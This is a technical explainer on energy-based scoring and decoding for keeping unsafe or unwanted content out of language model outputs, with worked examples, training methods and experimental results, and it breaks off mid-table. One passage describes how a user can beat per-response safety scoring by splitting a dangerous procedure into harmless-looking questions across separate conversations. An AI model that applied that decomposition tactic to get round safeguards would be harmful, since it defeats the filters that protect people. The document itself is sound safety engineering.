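# Energy-based scoring and decoding for constraining language model outputs

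## What an energy function over text is

An energy function over text takes a complete text and returns a single number, its energy, which is low for acceptable text and high for unacceptable text. The term comes from physics, where lower-energy states of a system at a given temperature are more likely. Combined with a language model, the function defines a new probability distribution over responses, in which a response's probability falls as its energy rises. Sampling from this distribution produces text much like the language model's own, without most of what the energy function marks as unacceptable. Developers can use this to keep dangerous advice out of a chatbot's answers without changing its underlying model.

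### Why rules about whole responses are hard to impose

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. A decoder (the program that turns these probabilities into text) then either samples a token or takes the most likely one, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A special end token stops the loop. Write x for the prompt and y = (y1, y2, ..., yT) for a response of T tokens. The probability of the whole response is then a product with one factor per token:

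p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × ... × p(yT | x, y1, ..., yT−1)

The standard name for a model of this form is autoregressive. Each step needs a sum over one vocabulary only, so generation is cheap.

Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and the developer's rule forbids dangerous advice. "Never mix bleach with ammonia" obeys the rule, but "For a stronger cleaner, mix bleach with ammonia" breaks it, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Both sentences end in the same four words, so banning the token "ammonia" would remove the warning along with the bad advice. Waiting until the text becomes dangerous doesn't work well either. "For a stronger cleaner, mix bleach with" is still harmless, and once the decoder adds "ammonia", it can no longer take back the words before it.

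At each step, the decoder needs some idea of how the response will end. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, count the lack of such lookahead among the main drawbacks of autoregressive generation. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, point out a theoretical limit as well. A standard model does only a polynomial amount of computation per token, meaning an amount that grows moderately with the length of the text, so it cannot represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities are harder than that to compute. A rule can therefore be easy to check on a finished response but impossible to translate efficiently into token probabilities, although this is a worst-case result and doesn't show that any particular safety rule is such a case.

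### The definitions

An energy function E(x, y) sidesteps the problem by looking at the response only when it is complete. An energy-based model (EBM) turns the energies into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) = the sum of exp(−E(x, y)) over all possible responses y

Z(x) is the partition function, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so their log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their energies. Energy is therefore measured in nats. One extra nat makes a response e ≈ 2.72 times less likely, and five extra nats make it about 148 times less likely. Because only differences in energy matter, adding 10 to the energy of every response to a prompt leaves their probabilities unchanged.

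Computing Z(x) is usually infeasible. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and the model generated 40 of them, so the sum has 50,096^40 terms, or about 10^188. An autoregressive model avoids this sum because its next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, so the probabilities of full sequences do too, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes. An autoregressive model is therefore also an EBM, with energy −log p(y | x) and Z = 1. A general energy function isn't normalized in this way, but it can score the entire sequence at once, as *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) notes, and doesn't have to be split into factors that each sum to one.

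An energy that had to describe text from scratch would need a high value for every string of gibberish. It is much easier to start from an existing language model, the base model, and write p0(y | x) for its probabilities. A residual EBM multiplies these by a correction:

P(y | x) = p0(y | x) × exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

The base model handles grammar and relevance, and the energy only has to specify where the base model's probabilities should change. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) shows that any EBM can take this form, and that the form is convenient when a good base distribution is available. The partition function also becomes easier to think about, since it is the average of exp(−E(x, y)) over the base model's responses, which sampling can estimate, though not always well.

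One more quantity, the strength β (beta), sets how heavily the energy counts against the base model. With it we get the target distribution, the one the decoder should sample from:

q(y | x) = p0(y | x) × exp(−β E(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is now the average of exp(−β E(x, y)) over the base model's responses. At β = 0 the target is the base model. As β grows, the target concentrates on the lowest-energy responses among those the base model can produce. It never adds a response to which the base model gives probability zero, because zero times anything is zero. Dai and Du write the same formula with a reward in place of the negative energy and with a temperature equal to 1/β, so a low temperature in their notation means a high strength here.

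The last definition measures how far the target has moved from the base model. The KL divergence is

KL(q ‖ p0) = the sum over all y of q(y | x) × log(q(y | x) / p0(y | x))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: KL(p0 ‖ q) is in general a different number. The KL divergence also explains why the target has an exponential in it rather than some other decreasing function. Of all distributions over responses, q is the one with the smallest value of

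β × (average energy) + (KL divergence from the base model)

so it is the best available trade between obeying the constraint and staying close to the original model, if one accepts this way of pricing the two.

### A worked example

Suppose the base model gives an unsafe answer to a particular prompt 2% of the time. We assign an energy of 5 nats to every unsafe answer and 0 to every safe one, with β = 1. Because the energy has only two values, the sum for Z reduces to two terms, and we can compute it by hand.

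| Step | Safe answers | Unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model's probability | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Energy | 0 | 5 |
| exp(−energy) | 1 | 0.006738 |
| Probability × exp(−energy) | 0.98 | 0.0001348 |
| Divided by Z = 0.98 + 0.0001348 = 0.9801348 | 0.99986 | 0.0001375 |

The unsafe share falls from 2% to about 0.014%, or roughly one answer in 7,300. Every safe answer becomes about 2% more likely, and the safe answers' relative probabilities stay the same. The KL divergence of the target from the base model is 0.019 nats, so the constraint changes the model's distribution very little for this prompt. Doubling the strength to β = 2 would square the factor of 148 and reduce the unsafe share to about one in a million.

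The result depends on how often the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. Suppose that on some other prompt 99% of them are. The same energy at the same strength again divides the odds by 148, but this only lowers them from 99:1 to about 2:3, so 40% of the answers are still unsafe. If every answer is unsafe, the energy changes nothing, because Z(x) rescales each prompt separately and the penalty cancels. So if the 2% in the example were an average across prompts, with one prompt in fifty always drawing an unsafe answer, the target would still be unsafe 2% of the time.

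The target distribution also determines how likely each token should be. Suppose that, for the first prompt, half of the base model's completions after the first token "For" are unsafe. The average of exp(−βE) over those completions, called the lookahead term, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0067, or about 0.503. Before any token is generated, the lookahead term is Z, here 0.980. Deng and colleagues derive the exact rule: the target's probability for a token is the base model's probability times the lookahead term after the token, divided by the lookahead term before it. "For" should therefore become 0.503 / 0.980 ≈ 0.51 times as likely as it was, even though the word itself is harmless. The true lookahead term is hard to compute because it is an average over every possible completion. Deng and colleagues estimated it from samples, found that generating text by this rule took too much computation to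 be practical, and used the method only to examine their model qualitatively.

### A short history

The idea of treating constraints as energies is about forty years old. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, described a network of on/off units in which the energy of a state measures how badly it violates a set of "weak" constraints, which penalize a solution that breaks them but don't rule it out. They trained the network by reducing what is now called the KL divergence between its distribution and the data, and reported that learning was very slow. Around 2000, Ronald Rosenfeld and others applied the approach to language with whole-sentence models, which can score a sentence by any property a computer can calculate, as Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) explain in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*. According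 to Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, the 2001 version reduced perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step) by only 1% and word error in speech recognition by only 0.4%, both in relative terms. In 2020, Deng and colleagues added a learned energy function to a fixed transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. On collections of books and news, their residual energy-based model had lower perplexity than ordinary autoregressive baselines, and human judges preferred its text. They trace the residual formula to the 2001 work, but they could now use strong pretrained networks for both the base model and the energy function. The tutorial by Dai and Du, dated 2 December 2026, describes several separately developed methods as operations on one kind of distribution.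 In their account, reranking finished responses and reward-guided decoding sample from the target distribution, while fine-tuning builds it into the model's weights.

### Scoring and decoding

Dai and Du separate the energy and how one learns it from the procedure that samples under it. For constraining a language model, this gives two tasks, either of which can fail while the other works. Scoring requires an energy that assigns high values to responses that are actually unacceptable and low values to the rest. Decoding requires a sampler that returns responses that follow the target distribution.

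A small example from Dai and Du shows how decoding can fail even when the energy is known exactly. The energy of a response is −log p0(y | x), so at β = 1 the target is proportional to the square of the base model's probability. The response can begin with token A, which has one completion of probability 0.4, or with token B, which has three completions of probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the target begins with A 57% of the time. Ordinary low-temperature decoding squares the probabilities token by token instead, which can look equivalent. It gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it begins with B 69% of the time.

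The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart from the outputs alone. Suppose that, for the prompt with 2% unsafe answers, the energy function misses one unsafe answer in ten, giving it 0 instead of 5. A perfect decoder will then return unsafe answers 0.22% of the time, about sixteen times the intended share, and increasing the strength can't bring this below 0.20%. Now suppose the energy function is perfect, but on one request in ten the decoder runs out of time and returns an ordinary sample from the base model. The unsafe share is then 0.21%. A test that only counts unsafe outputs can barely distinguish these cases, but the first needs a better energy function and the second needs more computation. The quickest check is to run the energy function on the unsafe answers that got through. If most of them score 0, the fault is in the scoring, and if they score 5, it is in the decoding.

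## Writing a constraint as an energy

In the worked example, every unsafe answer had an arbitrary energy of 5. Anyone who writes a constraint as an energy has to decide whether forbidden text should become impossible or only unlikely, and then choose such numbers.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint makes forbidden text impossible. Let b(x, y) be 1 if the response obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. If compliant responses have an energy of 0 and all others an infinite energy, exp(−βE) equals b(x, y) at any positive strength, and the target distribution is

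q(y | x) = p0(y | x) × b(x, y) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the sum of the base model's probabilities over compliant responses, is the probability that the base model complies. Dividing by it makes the target exactly the base model conditioned on compliance. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses this form for rules that every response must obey. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Responses with a curse word get probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities.

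The KL divergence of this target from the base model is −log Z(x), which is 0.02 nats when 2% of the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe and 4.6 nats when 99% are. If the base model never complies, Z(x) is zero and the target is undefined, so the developer needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal.

A soft constraint adds a finite penalty instead. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) describes this as lowering each text's log-probability by the degree to which it violates the constraint. This suits rules that a text can satisfy to varying degrees, such as politeness, and rules whose checker makes mistakes. Under a hard constraint, a harmless response that the checker wrongly flags can never be output.

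How large should the penalty be? Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a natural choice. Let G be the event that a judge finds the response acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the base model conditioned on G is proportional to p0(y | x) × P(G | x, y), which is the target distribution at β = 1 for the energy

E(x, y) = −log P(G | x, y)

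A response with a 99% chance of being acceptable then has an energy of 0.01 nats, one with a 50% chance has 0.69, and one with a 1% chance has 4.6. If the judge is always certain, the energy is either 0 or infinite, which gives the hard constraint again. So a soft constraint can also be a form of conditioning on an uncertain judgement.

### Rules about the whole population of responses

Some rules apply only to a model's responses as a whole. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were of women. A developer may want half to be of women, but no single biography of a man breaks that rule, so a filter has nothing to remove.

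Many distributions would satisfy the rule, including one that alternates between two fixed biographies. The maximum-entropy principle picks the one that assumes the least beyond the rule itself. With a base model as the starting point, this means the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from p0. Let φ(y) be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and let μ = 0.5 be its required average. To minimize the KL divergence under the two conditions that φ averages μ and that the probabilities sum to one, we add a multiplier for each condition:

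L = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p0(y)) − λ (Σ q(y) φ(y) − μ) − λ0 (Σ q(y) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

log(q(y) / p0(y)) + 1 − λ φ(y) − λ0 = 0

and therefore

q(y) = p0(y) × exp(λ φ(y)) / Z

This is a residual EBM with energy −λφ(y) and β = 1. The KL divergence is convex and the conditions are linear, so the solution is the unique minimum. Dai and Du show that replacing the KL divergence with other distance measures gives shapes other than the exponential, such as power laws with heavier tails.

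For the biographies, we can find λ by hand. The odds that a biography is about a woman must rise from 7.4 : 92.6 to 1 : 1, a factor of 12.5, so λ = log 12.5 ≈ 2.53 nats. The target lies 0.65 nats from the base model. This turns a rule about the population into an energy for single responses. But λ depends on the base model's own rate, so a developer who changes the base model has to fit it again.

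When there are several rules, each has its own λ, and there is usually no formula for calculating the λs. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the base model, weight each text by the exponential factor, and adjust the λs until the weighted averages match the required ones. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, rewrite this as a problem with a single peak, which standard solvers can handle. The problem has no solution if the sample lacks the texts needed to reach the required averages. In their simulations, this happened with high probability beyond 30 simultaneous constraints.

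A required share of 100% pushes λ to infinity, which gives a hard constraint again. Khalifa and colleagues could therefore use one formula to require that every biography be about a scientist and that half be about women. Smith and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. Only 18% of the children's stories it began with "Once upon a time there was a lawyer" had a female lawyer, and asking for equal numbers in the prompt still left a substantial imbalance. Both groups trained models toward their targets, which reduced the imbalances but did not remove them.

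### What the strength buys and costs

Research on fine-tuning reaches the same target distribution from another direction. It starts from a reward, which here is the negative energy, and looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the base model. To see that the target is the best possible answer, take any distribution p over responses and write out its total cost:

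β × (average energy under p) + KL(p ‖ p0)

= Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / (p0(y | x) exp(−βE(x, y))) )

= Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / (q(y | x) Z(x)) )

= KL(p ‖ q) − log Z(x)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals q, so the target distribution q has the lowest loss. Any other model's loss is higher by exactly its KL divergence from q, so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends reward minus KL as a measure for comparing trained models. The result holds wherever the reward comes from, including both human preferences and automatic checks of correctness, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. Korbak and colleagues, among others, use β for the inverse of the strength used here.

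Without the KL term, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective includes nothing that favors variety. Maximizing the target probability instead of sampling from the target has a similar effect. When Khalifa and colleagues trained a model that way to write very positive text, it produced the same sentence, a thank-you for supporting local journalism, in all 10,000 samples.

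Differentiating the average energy and the KL divergence with respect to β shows that, at strength β, lowering the average energy further increases the KL divergence by β nats per unit of energy. The table applies this to the prompt on which 99% of the base model's answers are unsafe and each unsafe answer has an energy of 5.

| Strength β | Unsafe answers | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
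| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4.56 |
| Hard constraint | 0% | 4.61 |

A large divergence is acceptable on this prompt because the developer wants to change the base model's habits. If all acceptable text has an energy of 0, the divergence cannot exceed −log of the probability that the base model complies, whatever the strength. This limit doesn't apply if the energy keeps falling as text gets "better". At high strength, the target then shrinks to the single lowest-energy response. If that response has 40 tokens, with an average surprisal of one nat per token under the base model, the divergence is 40 nats.

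Raw reward models behave in this second way. They are usually trained so that the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that people would prefer to an already good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Using the raw reward as negative energy with β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10, although a reader would barely notice the difference. With −log P(G | x, y) as the energy, where G now means beating the reference, the factor is 1.01. The flatter energy is usually better for a constraint because the divergence then comes from making bad responses less likely, rather than from separating good ones.

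### Combining constraints

Real policies contain many rules, and Dai and Du combine them by doing arithmetic on their energies. To require that a response obey two rules (AND), we add the energies. If each rule has an energy of 0 when a response obeys it and 5 when it doesn't, the sum is 0 only for responses that obey both. *Mix and Match* (2022) generates text from a weighted sum of this kind, with hand-set weights and scorers it treats as black boxes.

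Adding energies is exact under three conditions. The base model has to be counted only once, because multiplying two finished targets, p0 exp(−E1) and p0 exp(−E2), would square its probabilities. If the energies are negative log-probabilities of acceptance, the judgements have to be independent given the prompt and response. Suppose two classifiers, one for insults and one for harassment, respond to the same doubtful phrase and each give a 50% chance that it is acceptable. Adding their energies gives a joint chance of 25%, when it may still be 50%. Finally, the energies have to be added for whole responses, since combining them token by token gives a different distribution.

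For OR, we take the soft minimum:

E(x, y) = −log(exp(−E1(x, y)) + exp(−E2(x, y)))

Suppose an answer about medicine doses must either refer the user to a pharmacist or decline. With penalties of 5, a response that does one of these has an energy of about 0, one that does neither has 4.3, and one that does both has −0.69, a small bonus. Adding 3 to every value of E2 doesn't change the probabilities under AND, which sums the energies, but under OR it makes a response that only declines about 18 times less likely than one that only refers the user to a pharmacist.

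Learned energies include arbitrary constants of this kind. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) notes that sampling from a mixture of energy-based models requires the ratio of their partition functions. In a two-dimensional toy problem, *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) found that an OR of two learned energies favored one option because of a mismatch of 0.023 on a scale of about 62. If OR is the final step, Dai and Du propose avoiding the constants by picking one option at random with the desired probability, then sampling from that option's distribution alone.

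We express NOT by subtracting an energy. This is safe when the energy takes only two values, but risky otherwise, because subtraction rewards text for being as far as possible from the unwanted kind. *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020), an early demonstration of all three operations on images, reports that negation on its own produced chaotic textures, which lacked the unwanted concept but were not useful images. In text, the base model gives some protection against this, though a large enough subtracted term can outweigh it.

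Prohibiting a kind of text often doesn't require subtracting an energy. Let p be a classifier's probability that a response is unsafe, so that −log p is an energy for unsafe text. Subtracting that energy gives log p, which favors a response with p = 0.00001 over one with p = 0.001 by a factor of 100. The energy −log(1 − p) also penalizes unsafe text but treats these two responses almost identically.

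### Energies on different scales

Dai and Du warn that separately trained energies have no common scale. Take a safety energy equal to a classifier's probability that the text is unsafe, which runs from 0 to 1, and a style energy that runs from 0 to 10. The base model gives these two responses equal probability:

| Response | Safety energy | Style energy | Plain sum | 10 × safety + style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
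| Safe but clumsy | 0.05 | 6 | 6.05 | 6.5 |
| Dangerous but polished | 0.95 | 1 | 1.95 | 10.5 |

At β = 1, the plain sum makes the dangerous response e^4.1 ≈ 60 times more likely than the safe one. The classifier correctly distinguishes the two responses, but a safety energy between 0 and 1 can change the odds by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7. Multiplying the safety energy by 10 reverses the result, making the safe response about 55 times more likely.

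Mismatched scales also cause problems in training. *FLOORA* (2026), a language model for architectural design, is trained with checks scored between 0 and 1 and a reward model whose score has no fixed range. Without normalization, the reward model's score grew much larger than the check scores, and geometric correctness and compliance with functional requirements were substantially worse. Moderate rescaling fixed this, but too large a scale made both worse again.

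*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) lists the common ways to rescale scores and the weakness of each. Fixed weights need extensive tuning. Ranking the candidates discards the size of the differences between them, and rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 within each set of candidates is sensitive to outliers. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation usually relies on statistics collected beforehand, which may not hold for new kinds of input. For safety, any method that compares candidates only with each other also loses the absolute level of risk. Rescaling to the 0 to 1 range turns unsafe probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 into 0 and 1, and does the same to 0.98 and 0.99.

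It seems better to define every energy as −log of the probability that the response is acceptable on the property being scored. For reward models, Wang and colleagues do this by subtracting the reward of a reference response and applying a log-sigmoid, which turns the difference into a log-probability. Their reference for harmlessness is a stock refusal, and for helpfulness it is the estimated 85th percentile of the base model's own rewards on the prompt. They compare a response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both properties with one that has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The two responses have the same total raw reward, but the transformation favors the balanced one by a factor of 1.8. That preference is still mild if the first property is safety, and weighting the safety energy by 5 raises the factor to 29.

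Weights can fail even when the objectives are on a common scale. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when one objective is much easier than another, training often favors the easy one whatever the weights. They tested a remedy that gives credit for the easy objective only if the response passes a threshold on the hard one. In the table above, this rule would give the dangerous response the worst style energy, 10 instead of 1, and make the safe response about 130 times more likely without any weights.

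It also matters whether rewards are standardized before or after they are added. GRPO, a common fine-tuning algorithm, adds each response's rewards and then standardizes the totals across several responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues show that, with two responses, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. Meeting two requirements therefore counts no more than meeting one. Standardizing each reward before adding them keeps the difference.

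### Constraints that resist this form

An energy function must assign a number to every response, but a vague policy such as "be respectful" doesn't specify those numbers. Developers usually get them from human labels, which are often inconsistent. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in studies of fine-tuning from human feedback, among annotators or between annotators and researchers. If 30% of annotators object to a response, its energy is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36 nats. A response that every annotator finds slightly doubtful can get the same energy, although a policy might well treat the two differently. Splitting the policy into concrete questions helps because each answer can have its own energy, but someone still has to decide what the policy means.

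Rules about the user's intent are hard to write as an energy because E(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the response. A locksmith and a burglar who ask the same question and get the same answer also get the same energy. At best, the function can average over everyone who might send that prompt. If one in a thousand of them is a burglar, the probability of an acceptable outcome is 0.999 and the energy is almost zero. An energy that low may be reasonable for a question about locks but not for one about pathogens, because the probability of acceptance doesn't measure how bad an unacceptable outcome would be. The developer has to add severity as a separate term, or put evidence about the user into x.

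Whether a text meets a constraint can also depend on facts outside the text. Advice to take a particular medicine can become dangerous when the medicine is recalled, even though the wording hasn't changed. The scorer therefore needs the current list of recalls as input. An energy learned from last year's labels will misjudge advice about medicines recalled since then, however well it fitted those labels.

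Harm spread over several conversations is the hardest case. A user can split a dangerous procedure into ten harmless-looking questions and ask each in a new conversation. Each answer has an energy of 0, so their sum is also 0, even though the answers are dangerous in combination. A population-level rule doesn't help, since it fixes averages over responses regardless of which user receives them. In principle, the developer could define an energy over all ten conversations together, but would have to store them and know that they came from the same person. By the time the energy rose, the user would already have most of the answers.

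## Training the energy function

A developer can train a neural network to compute the energy when no rule or formula supplies it. The network reads a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number. It learns from positive examples, which are text the developer wants, and negative examples, which are text the energy should penalize.

The most direct method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the energy until the EBM gives the positives the highest possible probability. Dai and Du derive its gradient, which lowers the energy of the positives and raises the energy of samples from the EBM's current distribution. Every training step therefore needs fresh samples from the EBM, which is hard to sample from. Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw them, redraws one token at a time and has to score every word in the vocabulary at each position. In Deng and colleagues' setup, one pass over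 a 40-token continuation would have taken about two million runs of the energy network.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) replaces this sampling with a classification task. The negatives come from a fixed, known distribution, and the network learns to tell them from the positives. For a residual EBM, the natural source of negatives is the base model. One training step goes as follows:

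1. Take a prompt x and a wanted response y⁺ from the training set.
2. Sample a response y⁻ to the same prompt from the base model.
3. Compute the energies of both.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(E(x, y⁺))) + log(1 + exp(−E(x, y⁻))).

The loss comes from Bayes' rule. If a response is equally likely to be a positive or a negative, and the positives follow the EBM, the log-odds that it is a positive are log P(y | x) − log p0(y | x). Substituting P = p0 exp(−E) / Z cancels the base model's probability and leaves −E(x, y) − log Z(x). In its general form, NCE learns log Z as a separate parameter, so a logistic regression estimates both the energy and the partition function, as *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) explains. With text, every prompt would need its own parameter. Adding the same constant to the energy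 of every response to a prompt doesn't change their probabilities, so the network can instead absorb log Z(x) into the energy, and the log-odds become −E(x, y). Training then requires only samples, not Z or the base model's probabilities.

To find the optimum, write p_data for the distribution of the positives and consider a single response. Its average contribution to the loss is

p_data × log(1 + exp(E)) + p0 × log(1 + exp(−E))

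Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives exp(E) = p0 / p_data, so the best energy is

E*(x, y) = log( p0(y | x) / p_data(y | x) )

A response four times as likely under the base model as among the positives gets an energy of log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Multiplying p0 by exp(−E*) gives exactly p_data, so at β = 1 the target distribution is the distribution of the positives, and Z is 1. Using ten negatives per positive instead of one would add log 10 to every energy. This constant cancels among responses to the same prompt, but it can change which responses pass a fixed energy threshold.

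The result holds under three conditions. First, the base model and the positives must have the same support, meaning that each can produce any answer the other can. No energy function can make the model produce a kind of answer that the base model never writes, and the ideal energy is infinite for any kind that the base model writes but the positives never contain. Second, the network needs enough capacity to represent the log ratio, including the constant for each prompt. Third, the proof assumes unlimited data. Deng and colleagues couldn't guarantee that training had reached the optimum, so they kept estimating Z instead of assuming it was 1.

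### The 2020 experiments

Deng and colleagues gave their models prompts of 120 tokens and had them generate the next 40. The positives were the real continuations, from CC-News (about 16 billion words of news) and the Toronto Book Corpus (about half a billion words of fiction). The base model generated the negatives once, before the energy network was trained, with 16 per prompt for news and 128 for books. Because the energy network adds parameters, the comparison includes two autoregressive baselines with about as many parameters as the base model and energy network combined. The table gives perplexity on test data (lower is better).

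| Model | News | Books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone (203 million parameters) | 17.57 | 18.29 |
| Base model plus a token-by-token correction (203 million more) | 16.17 | 17.85 |
| One larger autoregressive model (408 million) | 15.74 | 16.99 |
| Base model plus left-to-right energy (203 million more) | 15.57–15.58 | 16.98–17.00 |
| Base model plus two-way energy (125 million more) | 14.61–14.64 | – |
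| Base model plus two-way energy pretrained on other text (355 million more) | 13.97–14.00 | 15.33–15.36 |

An energy network that read the text from left to right did about as well as a larger language model. The clear gain came from networks that read in both directions, which an autoregressive model can't do because it must predict each token before seeing the next. The advantage persisted with deeper models of equal size, where perplexity on news was about 12.4, against 13.92 for the language model. The first figure is approximate because it depends on the normalizing constant Z, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 samples. The resulting bounds on perplexity are reliable only with enough samples, but at the last token, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimated and exact values agreed closely.

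Human judges compared continuations of 333 news prompts. They preferred the smaller two-way energy model to the base model on 56% of prompts and to the larger autoregressive model on 58%. They preferred the larger two-way energy model to the same two models on 59% and 60% of prompts. They preferred the left-to-right energy model to the base model on only 53%, which could be due to chance. Judges had no strong preference for the larger autoregressive model over the base model, although its perplexity was almost two points lower, so perplexity is a poor guide to what readers notice.

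The positive examples were ordinary human writing, so the energy function learned to correct the base model's general faults rather than to enforce a rule. The base model was also very small by current standards, and stronger models have fewer of these faults.

### What newer learned energies add

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, train an energy function without negatives. They argue that contrastive training scales badly because the number of negatives that need a high energy grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. (This is less of a problem for a residual EBM, whose base model already makes most gibberish very unlikely.) Their model starts from a random guess about the next token and improves it with a few small steps of gradient descent on the energy. Training compares the final guess with the real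 token and adjusts the energy function so that the descent ends closer to that token. This requires differentiating through every descent step.

In experiments, energy-based transformers improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer recipe as data, model size and other resources grew. In one matched comparison, the energy-based model had higher (worse) perplexity on its pretraining data, 33.43 against 31.36, but lower perplexity on three of four other test sets. Making five guesses and keeping the one with the lowest energy improved performance by 10–14% late in training, up from 4–8% earlier. All of these language models were small, so the expected advantage at commercial scale is an extrapolation.

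Zhao and Tang (2026) found much less in a later test, reported in *Energy-Guided Recursive Model*. They used an energy-based transformer with 45 million parameters to generate eight candidate sets of predictions for each of 33,000 web documents.

| Method | Perplexity | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First candidate | 44.189 | – |
| Candidate with the lowest learned energy | 44.180 | 0.02% |
| Average of the eight candidates | 44.147 | 0.09% |
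| Average combined with a memory of observed continuations | 43.419 | 1.74% |

Choosing by the learned energy did worse than averaging, which requires no energy. Averaging itself helped little, so the eight candidates were probably almost identical, leaving little to choose between. Zhao and Tang picked one candidate by its summed energy, whereas Gladstone and colleagues chose separately for every token, which may also explain part of the difference.

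Learned energies appear to work better on puzzles. In *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026), the energy separates solved from unsolved boards, so the model can generate several candidate solutions and return the one with the lowest energy. Unlike a sentence, which has many acceptable continuations, a board is either solved or not. A safety rule with a clear test resembles a puzzle in this respect, but none of these three papers tests a safety constraint.

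### Ranking against several negatives

The logistic loss judges one response at a time. A ranking loss instead hides one positive, y0, among K negatives and asks the network to find it:

loss = −log( exp(−E(x, y0)) / Σ exp(−E(x, yk)) )

where the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. Dai and Du derive this from Bayes' rule too. Any constant in the energies for a prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the network no longer has to learn log Z(x). Researchers who train networks to represent images and text use the same loss under the name InfoNCE. The disadvantage is that the energies have no absolute level. A response with an energy of 3 to one prompt may be safer than a response with an energy of 1 to another, so neither a fixed threshold nor the OR operation works without further calibration.

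A ranking loss also puts the most weight on the hardest negatives. Suppose the positive has an energy of 0 and two negatives have energies of 1 and 5. The gradient pushes the first negative's energy up about 55 times as hard as the second's, because e⁴ ≈ 55. With more negatives, the gradient comes closer to that of maximum likelihood.

The choice of negatives therefore matters. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) found that negatives drawn from the model being trained led to a much smaller bias than random ones. For a chatbot, the easiest random negatives to obtain are answers to other people's questions. Training on these makes the energy function favor answers that fit their prompts, which the base model mostly does already. For this reason, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) combines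 one set of negatives for learning a model's general style with another, made of partly masked texts, for learning how particular sentences depend on each other.

With a single negative example, the ranking loss becomes log(1 + exp(E(x, y⁺) − E(x, y⁻))), the usual loss for training reward models on human preferences. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) uses this loss to give correct solutions lower energies than incorrect ones.

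### Training against a model behind an interface

Because NCE needs only samples, it also works when the base model is available only through a paid interface that returns text. In *BBox-Adapter*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained energy functions with 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters, which they call adapters, for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The positives were reference solutions, answers that GPT-4 preferred, or both, and the negatives were the system's other answers. After each round of training, they used new answers from the adapted system to update both sets. They also penalized large energies to keep training stable.

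The table gives scores in percent, using both kinds of positives for the adapter.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With the adapter | Fine-tuned through the provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
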